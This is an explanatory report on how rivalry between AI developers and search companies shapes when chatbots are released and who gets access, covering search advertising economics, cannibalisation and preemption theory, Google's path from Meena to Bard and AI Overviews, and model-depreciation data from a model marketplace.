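# How competition between AI developers and search companies shapes when chatbots are released and who gets access

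## The companies, the search business and the ways a chatbot is released

A chatbot is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released the best-known one, ChatGPT, to the public on 30 November 2022. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and many smaller firms have since released chatbots, and each watches the others. Google hesitated at first. Fortune (2026) describes it as flat-footed in late 2022 and a frontrunner since.

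Competition affects both release timing and access policy. Release timing is when a company announces a model or opens it to users. Access policy is the rules on who may use the model, when, how much and with which safeguards. A company that fears losing customers to a rival may launch sooner, admit more people at once or cut its tests short, but one with an older product to protect may prefer to wait. Google has such a product in its search engine, which brings in about half the revenue of its parent company, Alphabet. Chatbots can answer questions that people used to type into a search box.

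### How a search engine makes money

Search engines are free to use and make their money from advertisers. When someone types "running shoes", sellers of running shoes bid against one another in an automatic auction that lasts a fraction of a second. The winners' advertisements appear on the results page, and a seller pays Google when a user clicks on its advertisement. This example comes from *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2024), in which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The court found that advertisers spent more than $150 billion in 2021 to reach users of general search engines. From 2014 to 2021, Google's gross margin on search and related services (the share of revenue left after direct costs) was between 76% and 82% a year, which few businesses of that size match.

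Revenue from clicks is the number of paid clicks multiplied by the average price of a click. In the third quarter of 2026, paid clicks rose 8% from a year earlier and the price rose 4%, according to Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026), which takes both figures from Alphabet's filing with the US securities regulator. Together, these increases imply revenue growth of about 12%. Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026) gives the same growth for "Google Search and other", which brought in $63.35 billion of Alphabet's total $127.58 billion that quarter. The "other" covers advertising in services such as Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play app store, so search alone earns somewhat less.

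Google pays part of the money to partners that carry its advertisements or send it users. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026) lists $16.4 billion of these payments, called traffic acquisition costs, for the same quarter. The partners include the browser and phone makers that set Google as the default, the search engine a device uses unless its owner changes it.

### Which searches a chatbot can replace

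A search engine replies with links to pages that other people wrote, while a chatbot writes the reply itself. It does this with a large language model, a program that builds text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a short word or a piece of one) from patterns in the enormous body of text it was trained on. If someone asks which house plants survive in a dark hallway, the search engine returns gardening sites, perhaps with a nursery's advertisement above them. The chatbot names five plants and explains how often to water them. If the chatbot's answer is enough, the person never opens a results page and no ad auction takes place. Judge Amit Mehta, who decided the Google case, wrote in the later ruling on remedies, "More search queries means more ad auctions means more ad revenue" (Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*).

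Chatbots threaten some kinds of search much more than others. Mehta found in September 2025 that chatbots did not yet serve people who use a search engine to reach a particular website, and that they had not yet taken many commercial queries, such as those from shoppers, which advertisers want most. A search engine can therefore lose many questions about plants before its income suffers, and a count of lost queries overstates lost revenue as long as the shoppers stay. Chatbot makers have a strong incentive to change this.

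There was little evidence at that point that Google was losing queries to chatbots. Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen for the first time in 22 years, perhaps because of chatbots. Mehta said only that chatbots "may be having some impact". Google had meanwhile added generated answers to search. AI Overviews, introduced in 2024, puts a written summary on the results page, and AI Mode lets users ask longer questions and follow-ups. Mehta noted that US queries on Google had risen by 1.5 to 2% since AI Overviews arrived.

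Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, argues that both features bring extra queries, most fully in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026). In October he said that queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years, but advertising has not kept pace. Paid clicks grew 11% over the first nine months of 2026 but only 8% in the third quarter, so they must have grown by more than 11% in the first half. Growth in search revenue also slowed, from 17% in the second quarter to 12% in the third. These figures don't show that chatbots caused the slowdown, and search revenue is still growing. But a company can report faster growth in queries even while growth in paid clicks slows.

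### What each company brings

Google is the leading search incumbent, meaning a company with an established search engine that earns money from advertising beside the results. It handled nearly 90% of US search queries in 2020, and almost 95% of those on mobile devices. It also owns the Android operating system for phones and the Chrome browser, so it can present a new assistant to people who weren't looking for one. According to Thurrott's *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (2026), five Google products have more than 3 billion users each: Search, Android, Chrome, Gmail and YouTube. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and uses them alongside chips from Nvidia. Even so, Pichai said in July 2026 that Google could not supply all the computing its customers wanted.

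Microsoft also has a search engine, Bing, with roughly 6% of US queries in the court's figures. Bing earned less than $12 billion from advertising in 2022, when Google's search business earned over $162 billion. Microsoft's larger assets are the Windows operating system, the Edge browser that comes with it, and a stake in OpenAI. It also develops its own models, though Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, notes that its chief executive has publicly said he is comfortable with others leading at the frontier, meaning in the most capable models available at a given date.

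OpenAI started with neither a search engine nor an operating system. People sought out its product by name, and the company has since signed distribution deals with Apple, Microsoft, T-Mobile and Yahoo, among others. Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, is a former OpenAI researcher, makes the chatbot Claude. It sells much of its service to businesses, partly through the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google.

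The makers of open-weight models compete differently. They publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and uses to produce its output, so that anyone can run the model on their own machines. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the Chinese company Alibaba, which gives away the weights of its Qwen models and charges customers who would rather have Alibaba run the models for them. Companies move in and out of this group. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but withheld those of Muse Spark in April 2026. OpenAI released the gpt-oss models with open weights in August 2025 but kept its best models closed. Google also has both open and closed models, and its small open Gemma models had passed 900 million downloads by July 2026.

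### How many people use them

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gave the company's latest count, 1.2 billion "collective" weekly users, which may include people who use only its products other than ChatGPT. AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) had reported on 1 August that OpenAI had passed one billion, some months after its target of early 2026. US media blamed growing competition for the delay.

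Alphabet announced on 28 October 2026 that Google's chatbot app, Gemini, had more than 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year before (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion counts weekly users, and everyone active in a given week is also active in that month, so OpenAI's lead is larger than the two figures suggest. In the United States, however, the gap has narrowed quickly. The measurement firm Comscore estimated that ChatGPT's share of the prompts Americans typed into seven assistants fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore did not disclose the size of its panel, so the trend is more trustworthy than the exact shares.

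The AI features inside Google Search reach even more people. Cai (2026) reported on 19 May 2026 that AI Overviews had 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had about 1 billion. By 22 July, Pichai was reporting more than 1 billion for AI Mode. These figures aren't directly comparable with ChatGPT's, because people can see an AI Overview during an ordinary search without choosing to use a chatbot.

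### Rivals that own shares in one another

Some of these companies own stakes in their competitors. Siegler points out that Microsoft and Amazon are each large investors in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Alphabet also holds shares in Anthropic. 凤凰网 reports that Alphabet gained $99.0 billion in the second quarter of 2026 on its stakes in companies such as Anthropic and the rocket maker SpaceX, then lost $8.66 billion on them in the third.

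The companies also share revenue. Reuters' *OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes how Anthropic pays part of its revenue to partners including Amazon and Google, while OpenAI pays a share to Microsoft. When a business picks Claude over Gemini, Google loses a customer for its model but may still earn income as a cloud provider and gain as a shareholder. This only partly offsets the loss, since Google keeps all the revenue from Gemini but only a share of Anthropic's. Both OpenAI and Anthropic filed in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, which would bring in many more owners.

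### Who may use a new model

Between a finished model and a public product lie several intermediate forms of access, which companies combine as they like.

| Form of access | Who can use the model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The company's own staff | A team on Google's Chrome browser builds software with Antigravity, Google's platform for AI agents (Pichai) |
| Private beta | A small group that the company picks before opening the product to all | Anthropic tried out Claude with a few firms, including Notion, before its launch in March 2023 |
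| Invitation | Holders of a code, which existing users can often pass on | OpenAI's video app Sora in the autumn of 2025 |
| Waitlist | People who join a public queue, in batches | Microsoft's chatbot in Bing in February 2023 |
| Paid tier | Subscribers to a particular plan | Gemini 4 Argon, for consumers on Google's AI Pro and Ultra plans only, from October 2026 (Rijo) |
| Developer interface (API) | Programmers, whose own software sends requests to the model on the company's servers | Notion's External Agents feature, which runs on Claude (Xu and colleagues) |
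| Trusted access | Vetted users, who get a stronger or less restricted model than the public | Gemini 4 Carbon, at first for a group of cyber defenders only (Rijo) |
| General availability | Anyone in the countries served | The free version of the Gemini app |
| Open weights | Anyone who downloads the model | Alibaba's Qwen |

A chatbot can be available to everyone while its best model is not. On 9 October 2026 free Gemini accounts lost the two stronger models in the range and were left with only Flash-Lite, the lightest. Google could make that change overnight because Gemini runs on its own servers. In every row of the table except the last, the company can likewise tighten a safeguard, lower a limit or shut a user out. The last row is open-weight release, where the company has no such control over copies of the weights on other people's computers. By August 2026 outside developers had published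 more than 150,000 modified versions of Qwen, which Alibaba could not recall even if it wanted to. An open-weight release is therefore the one access decision that a company cannot correct later.

Companies also release products in steps, for two different reasons. In a gradual rollout, a company admits users a few at a time because computing capacity, cost or reliability limits how many it can serve. In a staged release, it does so to study the model's risks, or to let others prepare their defences, before everyone has access. Both look much the same to outsiders, who see that some people have the product and others are waiting. Extra chips are enough to finish a gradual rollout, and it matters little who goes first, so paying customers often do. In a staged release, the company chooses the first users to suit the purpose of the release. When Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to people who defend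 computer networks, even subscribers to its most expensive plan had to wait.

The motive is harder to identify in many cases. Google gave no reason in its help pages for removing the stronger models from free accounts. Either the computing shortage that Pichai described in July or a wish to sell more subscriptions would explain the change.

A company makes a pre-announcement when it announces a product before people can use it. Google unveiled its Gemini 3.5 family on 19 May 2026 and promised the Pro version for the following month, as Newsquawk's *Google (GOOGL) CEO at I/O* reported at the time. But on 22 July Pichai told investors that Gemini 3.5 Pro was "currently in testing", so any competitor that had planned around a June release had relied on a date that Google missed.

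A company can release one product and announce another at the same event. According to *OpenAI年度发布会实录*, by the Chinese technology blog 赛博禅心 (2026), OpenAI used its September developer conference to open Dots, its always-on personal agents, to Pro and Business Premium subscribers that same day, and to promise shared slide-editing within weeks. A launch date is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether it marks the announcement, the first users' access or the opening to everyone. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, was announced and reached its first users on 28 October 2026, but it was not yet open to everyone that day.

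## Deciding whether to launch a product that competes with your own

Deciding whether to launch a product is harder when it would take sales from one the company already sells, a loss that economists call cannibalisation. Google faced this risk because its own chatbot could replace searches that earned it advertising revenue. But if Google held back and another company launched, Google could lose the same searches without earning anything from a chatbot of its own. Economists have argued since the 1960s about which of these risks is greater.

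### What an established company gains, and what it can lose

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a newcomer. Suppose a monopolist earns a profit of 60 a year, and a new technology would earn 100 a year for whoever owned it. A newcomer that developed it would gain 100, but the monopolist would gain only 40, because the new profit would replace the old. If the technology cost 50 a year to develop, only the newcomer would have reason to develop it. *Competition and Innovation* (Shapiro, 2012) quotes Arrow calling the monopolist's existing power "a strong disincentive to further innovation". The economist Jean Tirole later gave the idea its usual name, the replacement effect.

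Arrow was writing about cheaper ways to make an existing good, and he assumed the inventor had a permanent exclusive right. Gilbert's *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (2006) finds no general rule for new products, because a company that owns both the old product and the new one can sell them to different customers and may earn more from the pair than a newcomer could earn from the new one alone. A chatbot is a new product, and Google could in principle use one to send people to its advertisers.

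The Minneapolis Fed points out that Arrow also ruled out a rival that might buy the technology and enter the market, so a monopolist that declines to innovate keeps its 60. In 1982 Gilbert and David Newbery added such a rival. Suppose the rival will develop the technology if the monopolist does not, in which case the monopolist would earn 30 and the rival 45. The monopolist would earn 100 if it developed the technology itself, so the technology is worth 70 to the monopolist and only 45 to the rival, and the monopolist should outspend the rival. The same holds whenever one company alone would earn more than two competing companies would earn together (here 100 against 75). Launching early to get ahead of a rival is called pre-emption.

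Gilbert and Newbery assumed that a company that spends enough is certain to succeed. Reinganum, in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, examined what happens when success is partly luck. The monopolist then keeps its income of 60 until somebody succeeds, and spending more mainly ends that income sooner. She found that the monopolist invests less than the challenger if the winner takes a large enough share of the market. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that pre-emption disappears once companies can sell patents to one another, because the more efficient developer then always wins the race.

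The pre-emption argument applies poorly to chatbots because no company has an exclusive right to make them. If Google had launched one in 2021, it might have won users early and made investors wary of smaller rivals, but it could not have stopped OpenAI from launching too.

### Hard disks, where an economist measured both effects

Theory alone can't settle which effect is stronger. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured the effects in the hard-disk industry between 1981 and 1998, when desktop computers moved from 5.25-inch drives to 3.5-inch ones. Across four such changes in disk size, only about half of the established makers adopted the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers.

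Igami took his data from annual trade reports that list the world's disk makers firm by firm. He first estimated how readily buyers switched between old and new drives as prices changed, then worked out production costs from the prices that competing makers charged. These estimates let him calculate what a maker would have earned in any year against any number of competitors. He then modelled the choice an established maker faced each year, which was to quit, carry on with old drives or pay a one-off cost to start making new ones. In the model, each maker expects its rivals to make similar calculations. He estimated the one-off costs by finding the values that best explained what the firms did.

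Igami then simulated the industry's history with one motive removed at a time. To remove cannibalisation, he split each established maker into two independent companies, one that sold old drives and one that could launch new drives without regard for sales of the old ones. The gap between established makers and newcomers shrank by 57%. To remove pre-emption, he simulated established makers that assumed newcomers would not react to them, and 38% fewer of them adopted the new drives. Both motives were strong, but cannibalisation was stronger in this industry. Igami also estimated that established makers could adopt the new drives more cheaply than newcomers, which counts against the common belief that big companies are late because they are clumsy. That comparison is less secure because the newcomers' figure includes the cost of entering the industry.

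In Igami's 2013 draft of the paper, the share due to cannibalisation was 51%, so the figure depends somewhat on how he set up the model. In the same draft, an established maker's chance of adopting the new drives rose to 37% a year in 1988 and then fell to 1%. By then about a dozen firms were making them, and one more could not expect to recover its costs. A company that waits to see how the market develops may therefore wait too long.

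*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey of such studies, cautions that their results depend on the details of each industry and are hard to extend to others. It adds that pre-emption is hard to remove cleanly from a model, because newcomers are then acting on false beliefs. The 57% is certainly not an estimate for Google. A 3.5-inch drive did much the same job as a 5.25-inch one, while a chatbot replaces only some searches. Launching a smaller drive also didn't put a disk maker's reputation at risk, as launching a chatbot could for Google.

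### A worked example

A small example puts cannibalisation, the loss to a rival and the risk to reputation together. Suppose a search incumbent expects these yearly profits from its whole business:

| | Rival does not launch | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent holds back** | 100 | 70 |
| **Incumbent launches** | 90 | 80 |

With no rival, an incumbent that launches a chatbot loses 10 in advertising. If a rival launches one, the incumbent is 10 better off with its own chatbot than without one. In either case, the incumbent also loses 5 in reputation by launching, because its chatbot will make embarrassing mistakes.

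Let p be the chance that the rival launches. If the incumbent holds back, it expects 100(1 − p) + 70p, which is 100 − 30p. If it launches, it expects 90(1 − p) + 80p − 5, which is 85 − 10p. Launching is better when 85 − 10p is greater than 100 − 30p, so the incumbent should launch only if it thinks p is above 0.75.

An incumbent that put the chance of a rival launching at 60% would hold back, and given what it knew, that would be the right decision even if the rival launched a month later. A late launch therefore does not by itself show that the company decided badly.

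The threshold is sensitive to the reputational cost. Without that cost, it falls to one half. If the cost is 10, it reaches 1, and the incumbent gains nothing by launching even when the rival is certain to launch. The threshold is lower if launching would deter the rival. With complete deterrence, launching brings in 85 for certain, which beats holding back when p is above one half. If the rival has already launched, p is 1, and the incumbent gets 75 by launching or 70 by holding back.

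### Google from Meena to Bard

Google had a capable chatbot long before it offered one to the public. In January 2020 its researchers presented Meena, a model with 2.6 billion parameters. On a scale that averaged how often replies made sense and how often they were specific, Meena scored 79% and people scored 86%. Google published the research but did not release a public demonstration, citing safety and bias. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that two of the project's engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed for a public demonstration without success. They left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI.

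Google demonstrated LaMDA, Meena's successor, at its developer conference in May 2021 by having it hold a conversation as the planet Pluto. Outsiders first got to try it in August 2022, when Google opened its AI Test Kitchen app to small groups of Americans. The app limited them to a few narrow exercises, including one that kept the conversation to dogs.

OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later. At a staff meeting in December, a Google employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity, having had LaMDA for so long. Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, answered that Google had to move "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the "reputational risk", according to Entrepreneur, citing CNBC. He added that Google still wanted to get the technology into real products. BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival* reports that Dean and Pichai told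 staff that Google's technology had similar capabilities, but that Google's reputation would suffer more from a public release.

By then Pichai was already changing course. Within three weeks of ChatGPT's release, he had "upended" the work of several groups to respond to it, according to Grant and Metz of The New York Times. Google moved staff from research, Trust and Safety, and other departments to help build and release new AI products before a conference expected in May. Someone in management reportedly declared a "code red". Fortune (2023) noted in April that Pichai had since said the phrase wasn't his, but had not denied that someone used it. Google also asked its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, for help, according to Tabahriti's *Google called on cofounders Larry Page and Sergey Brin in ChatGPT fightback*.

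On 1 February 2023, Fortune (2023) described an internal Google memo instructing one AI team to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT". A spokesperson declined to confirm that a public chatbot was coming. Pichai announced one, Bard, on 6 February, the day before Microsoft presented its new Bing. Bard ran on a smaller version of LaMDA, and at first only selected testers could use it.

The announcement included an animated example in which Bard claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. A European telescope in Chile had done so in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, and Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8% that day, which took about $100 billion off the company's market value. Google had also held an event in Paris that day that offered little new, and investors had just seen Microsoft's demonstration, so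 some of them were probably also reacting to the prospect of a stronger competitor in search. Google's staff called the Bard demonstration "demoralizing", and at a meeting on 2 March they pressed Pichai for the plan, Mollman (2023) wrote.

Google opened Bard to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March, through a waitlist. In April, Bloomberg reported that members of the company's AI ethics team had judged Bard not ready and the team's head, Jen Gennai, had overruled their risk assessment. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone, and that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited, experimental launch with disclaimers. In both accounts, Google went ahead after reviewers raised objections; the dispute is over whether this was a normal decision by the people in charge or a way to bypass the reviewers. Google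 dropped the waitlist on 10 May and extended Bard to some 180 countries and territories.

### Why Google waited

Cost is the easiest explanation to test, and it can explain only part of Google's caution. In February 2023 Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. At the scale of Google's search business, that is a large expense, and it can explain why Google ran Bard on a smaller model and admitted people gradually. But a demonstration for a few thousand people would have cost Google very little, and in 2020 it declined to offer one.

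Another explanation for Google's delay is that the product was not good enough. Chatbots hallucinate, meaning they produce false statements in the same confident style as true ones. In an April 2023 television interview quoted in Murray (2023), Pichai said that "no one in the field has yet solved the hallucination problem". Bard had the problem too, and Google released it even though, in Bloomberg's account, one employee had called it "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch. Concerns about quality may well have held Google back in 2020 or 2021, but by March 2023 they were no longer enough to prevent a launch.

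Executives cited the risk to Google's reputation, and there is good evidence that this was a reason. The narrow exercises in the AI Test Kitchen are what a company would design if it feared embarrassing answers. Curry (2022), in *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*, reports that James Manyika, a senior vice president, told a conference in December 2022 that the technology brought "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges". Still, Dean was answering employees who thought the company had missed its chance, and caution was a more flattering reason to give them than fear of losing advertising income.

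None of the executives in these accounts mentioned cannibalisation. This is weak evidence that it didn't influence them, because the US Justice Department was suing Google over its search monopoly at the time, and admitting that the company had held back a product to protect its advertising would have been very damaging. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee who ran an AI company, stated the problem most clearly when he told Grant and Metz that if Google gave the perfect answer to every query, "you won't click on any ads". Google also kept Bard separate from search. Its leaders told staff at the March meeting that Bard was a companion and not a search product, and Bard had a button that sent users to ordinary Google results to check its answers. Both choices would protect the page with the advertisements, though the button was also a sensible precaution for a program that gets facts wrong.

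Between November 2022 and February 2023, Google's advertising business, its costs per query and the hallucination problem all stayed much the same, but a rival had launched. This matches the case in the example where p goes to 1 and a launch that was not worthwhile before becomes worthwhile. The risk of losing business to a rival was also real. By April 2023, Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Bing as the default search engine on its phones, a contract that Fortune put at $3 billion a year.

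Google also learned from ChatGPT's success that millions of people wanted a chatbot even though it made mistakes. The Decoder notes that this success surprised even OpenAI and Microsoft. Google could expect the public to be more forgiving than its executives had feared, so the risk to its reputation fell just as the threat from a rival rose. Either change would have pushed Google towards a launch, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. Igami could separate the motives of disk makers because he had records of many firms over 18 years, whereas Google's decision happened once. The sequence of events is convincing evidence that ChatGPT led Google to launch Bard sooner, but it doesn't show how much of the earlier delay was due to advertising and how much to reputation, since both mattered far more to Google than to a start-up.

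### Putting generated answers into search

Bard did not change Google's search results page, but Google soon began changing the page itself, which put its main source of income directly at stake. In May 2023, it started an experiment that showed generated summaries above the usual links to people who signed up. On 14 May 2024, it renamed the summaries AI Overviews and showed them to everyone in the United States, with no sign-up required.

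Within days, users were sharing absurd overviews. One included a suggestion to mix glue into pizza sauce so the cheese would stick, which seems to have come from an old joke on the discussion site Reddit. Another included advice to eat a small rock every day, which originated in the satirical newspaper The Onion. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote on 30 May that some of the circulating screenshots were fake but others were real. She blamed the real ones partly on questions that hardly anyone had written about seriously. Google kept the feature but made more than a dozen changes. For example, it limited the use of satire and of posts by ordinary users, and it stopped showing overviews for some kinds of query.

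Google's launch of AI Overviews in 2024 is hard to reconcile with reputation as the main reason for its earlier delay. People who used Bard had gone to a separate site that Google labelled an experiment. AI Overviews appeared by default in the product people trusted most, so a mistake there could do more harm to Google's reputation than a mistake in a demonstration of LaMDA. Stronger competition and better models partly explain why Google accepted that risk. But an overview also keeps the user on a results page, where Google can still auction advertising space, and in October 2024 Google began placing advertisements inside the overviews. This is the advantage that Gilbert described for a company that owns both the old product and the new one.

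AI Mode replaces the list of links with a conversation, so it resembles a chatbot much more closely than an AI Overview does and leaves Google less of the old results page to protect. Google introduced it in March 2025 as an experiment for paying subscribers, then opened it to all users in the United States in May and began testing advertisements in it that same month.

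## Deciding whether to launch first or follow

Google had advertising income to protect when it considered releasing a public chatbot, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic had none in 2022. All three had a chatbot in development and reason to think another company might launch first. A company in that position can try to launch first or follow a rival with a better product. The choice depends on what early customers are worth, how much a follower can learn by watching, and how quickly a finished model loses its value.

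### Why companies launch earlier than they would alone

A company may launch earlier to pre-empt a rival even when it cannot shut that rival out of the market. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) analyses two companies that can each adopt a new technology at any time. In an example with the same structure, two companies are building chatbots that improve every month, so a later launch goes better. The table gives the profit each would earn over the life of its product.

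| Month of the first launch | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of the company that goes first | 30 | 50 | 65 | 75 | 80 | 78 |
| Profit of the company that follows | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A company that was certain to go first would launch in month 10 and earn 80. But if its rival knows the plan, the rival can launch in month 9 and earn almost as much, instead of following and earning 50. The first company can foresee this and aim for month 8, which gives the rival reason to choose month 7. This continues until month 4, when going first earns exactly as much as following. One company launches then, six months before the best date for a company certain to go first, and both earn 50. Fudenberg and Tirole call this rent equalisation, because the threat of pre-emption removes the whole advantage of being first. They found that profits need not be equal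 with more than two companies.

They also found that companies don't always race to launch first. If both would earn 85 by launching together in month 14, neither gains by launching earlier, since going first would earn it at most 80. Both can then wait, provided each trusts the other to do the same. A company that expects its rival to launch in month 4 has no such reason to wait, so the outcome depends on what each company believes about the other as well as on the profits.

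The race also requires companies to see and respond to each other's moves. Fudenberg and Tirole contrast their result with an earlier one by Reinganum, in which companies commit to launch dates in advance and always launch at different times. Because they can't change those dates, they can't respond to a rival by launching earlier.

### When it pays to follow

In the table, the follower earns the same whatever the leader does. In practice, it can learn from the leader, at no cost, whether people want the product, which mistakes they forgive and what they will pay for. If these lessons raise the follower's profit from 50 to 85, neither company wants to go first. Both may then wait longer than either would alone, each hoping the other will take the risk.

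A company gains most from following when demand is uncertain and products are easy to copy, and from launching first when early customers stay out of habit, as they sometimes have in contests between browsers and search engines. Chatbots partly fit both cases. A developer can't hide what its chatbot does, and a competent laboratory can build something similar within months, but people used to one assistant may see no reason to try another.

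A head start might also make rivals give up. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed that under some conditions an arbitrarily small lead can be enough, because rivals expect to lose. This depends on whether the company behind can leapfrog, meaning jump straight into the lead. AI developers routinely leapfrog each other, so a small lead is unlikely to drive anyone out.

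### How quickly a released model loses its buyers

The value of launching a few weeks sooner depends on how long a model stays attractive. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures this with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. Its customers are mostly programmers, who can switch models by changing one line of text.

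The three researchers rebuilt the marketplace's history from 437 archived copies of its rankings pages and, for recent weeks, from its own data service. For each version of a model, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they multiplied the tokens it processed each week by its list price to get its revenue, then calculated its share of all revenue from paid versions. The data cover 358 versions from 41 developers between February 2024 and October 2026. The researchers counted a version as frontier if it was among the most capable tenth of those on sale when it arrived.

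Buyers take a few weeks to adopt a new version, so the researchers measured decline from four weeks after launch. From that point, the median frontier version had lost half its revenue share after twelve weeks and three quarters after twenty, and it kept about 4% of its share after a year. Fitting a steady rate of decline to all 62 frontier versions gave 0.070 log points a week, which means a version loses nearly 7% of its remaining share each week. At that rate its share halves in ten weeks, slightly faster than the median path.

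A model version's share of revenue can fall much faster than its income. Revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less in dollars than at the start. But OpenRouter has grown faster than the big developers. If its revenue had grown only as fast as theirs, the same version's income would have fallen by 67 to 78%.

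Zhang and colleagues also worked out which products took the lost share. They used versions at least 26 weeks old with unchanged prices as a baseline. Such a version is the same product from week to week, so when its share falls, the alternatives must have become more attractive. From this baseline, they divided each version's decline among the products that gained. Newer versions from rival developers took 84% of the average first-year loss, the developer's own newer versions took 14%, and price changes on older versions had almost no effect.

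The estimate that rivals cause four fifths of the decline is less certain than the speed of the decline, because it rests on 28 versions that were still on sale after a year. When the researchers allowed for buyers favouring a developer they already used, that developer's own newer versions accounted for about a third of the loss, though rivals remained the largest cause. The rivals' share fell to about two thirds under a different definition of the frontier, and to about half when the comparison was with versions at least a year old. Individual cases also vary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of paid revenue on the marketplace in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that share within four weeks of the release of Anthropic's own next model, although rivals released comparable models in the same weeks.

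### What it costs to hold back a finished model

While a developer holds back a finished model, its rivals improve. If the model loses share at the same rate as one already on sale, a four-week delay leaves it with e^(−0.070 × 4), or 76%, of the share it would have had if launched immediately. Zhang and colleagues repeated the measurement for twelve kinds of work and found that the rate differs greatly by use. The table applies their rates to two lengths of delay.

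| Use | Loss per week (log points) | Starting share after a 4-week delay | Starting share after a 12-week delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All uses, by revenue | 0.070 | 76% | 43% |
| Programming | 0.081 | 72% | 38% |
| Legal work | 0.031 | 88% | 69% |
| Role-play | 0.024 | 91% | 75% |
| Health | 0.018 | 93% | 81% |
| Translation | 0.000 | 100% | 100% |

The rows for single uses show shares of tokens, not revenue. Programming makes up half of the marketplace's classified traffic and largely determines the overall figure. Programmers' tools fail when the model fails, so their makers move quickly to anything more capable. A translator whose current model is good enough gains less by switching. The zero for translation somewhat understates how much translators switch, because model versions used for translation keep gaining users for most of their first year, and the measurement averages that growth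 with the later decline. After its peak, a version does lose share in translation, but slowly.

The 76% is rough and probably too low, because part of the usual decline comes from the developer's own later models, which don't hurt a model still waiting for release. If we count only the 84% of the decline that went to rivals, the delayed model would start with 79%. The company also loses less than the table might suggest. From launch onwards, the delayed model has the same share as it would have had by that date anyway, so the company loses only the sales of the four missing weeks. In a market of constant size, those weeks would bring in 24% of the model's lifetime revenue, or about 15 to 18% if the market grew as fast as OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue has. Both calculations leave out the few weeks buyers take to adopt a model, which a delay also postpones.

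A company can recover the share it loses by launching late if it uses the time to improve the model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that an advantage of one standard deviation on their capability scale, which combines scores from many tests, multiplies a version's share by about fifteen. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would therefore offset a four-week delay, and the best available models improve by that much in about five weeks. Four weeks of safety testing usually don't change those scores, so a company that delays only for testing doesn't recover the lost share this way.

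A company that delays one release can still build the next model, though. When a release puts a developer ahead of the other leading developers, its capability lead shrinks by 0.5 to 0.7 log points a year, or about 4 or 5% over four weeks. If the company continues its research during the delay, it gives up some sales but keeps most of its technical position.

### A model of the release race

If a version loses its buyers this fast, developers have to keep releasing new ones. Zhang and colleagues built a game to find out how often two competitors would do so. The two developers are identical, and they share the market with an open-weight model. Each month goes as follows:

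1. Research advances, so the best model that either developer could release becomes slightly more capable.
2. Each developer chooses whether to release or wait, without knowing what the other has chosen that month.
3. A developer that releases pays a fixed cost, and its version is now fully up to date. One that waits pays nothing, and its version falls one more month behind.
4. Buyers divide their spending according to how capable each version is. A version one month newer than its rival earns about 27% more.

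Each developer keeps 60% of its revenue and values next year's profit at 90% of this year's. Its strategy is a rule for whether to release or wait, given each combination of its own lag and its rival's. The researchers guessed one developer's rule, computed the other's best reply, then the first one's best reply to that, and so on until neither rule changed. They also computed what a cartel and a social planner would do. The cartel maximises the developers' joint profit, while the social planner is an imagined authority that counts the benefit to buyers as well as the profits.

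| Cost of a release (% of yearly market revenue) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 to 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases a year by each competitor | 6 | 4 | 4 | no stable answer | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Months between a rival's release and one's own | 1 | 2 | 2 | – | 6 | 5 |
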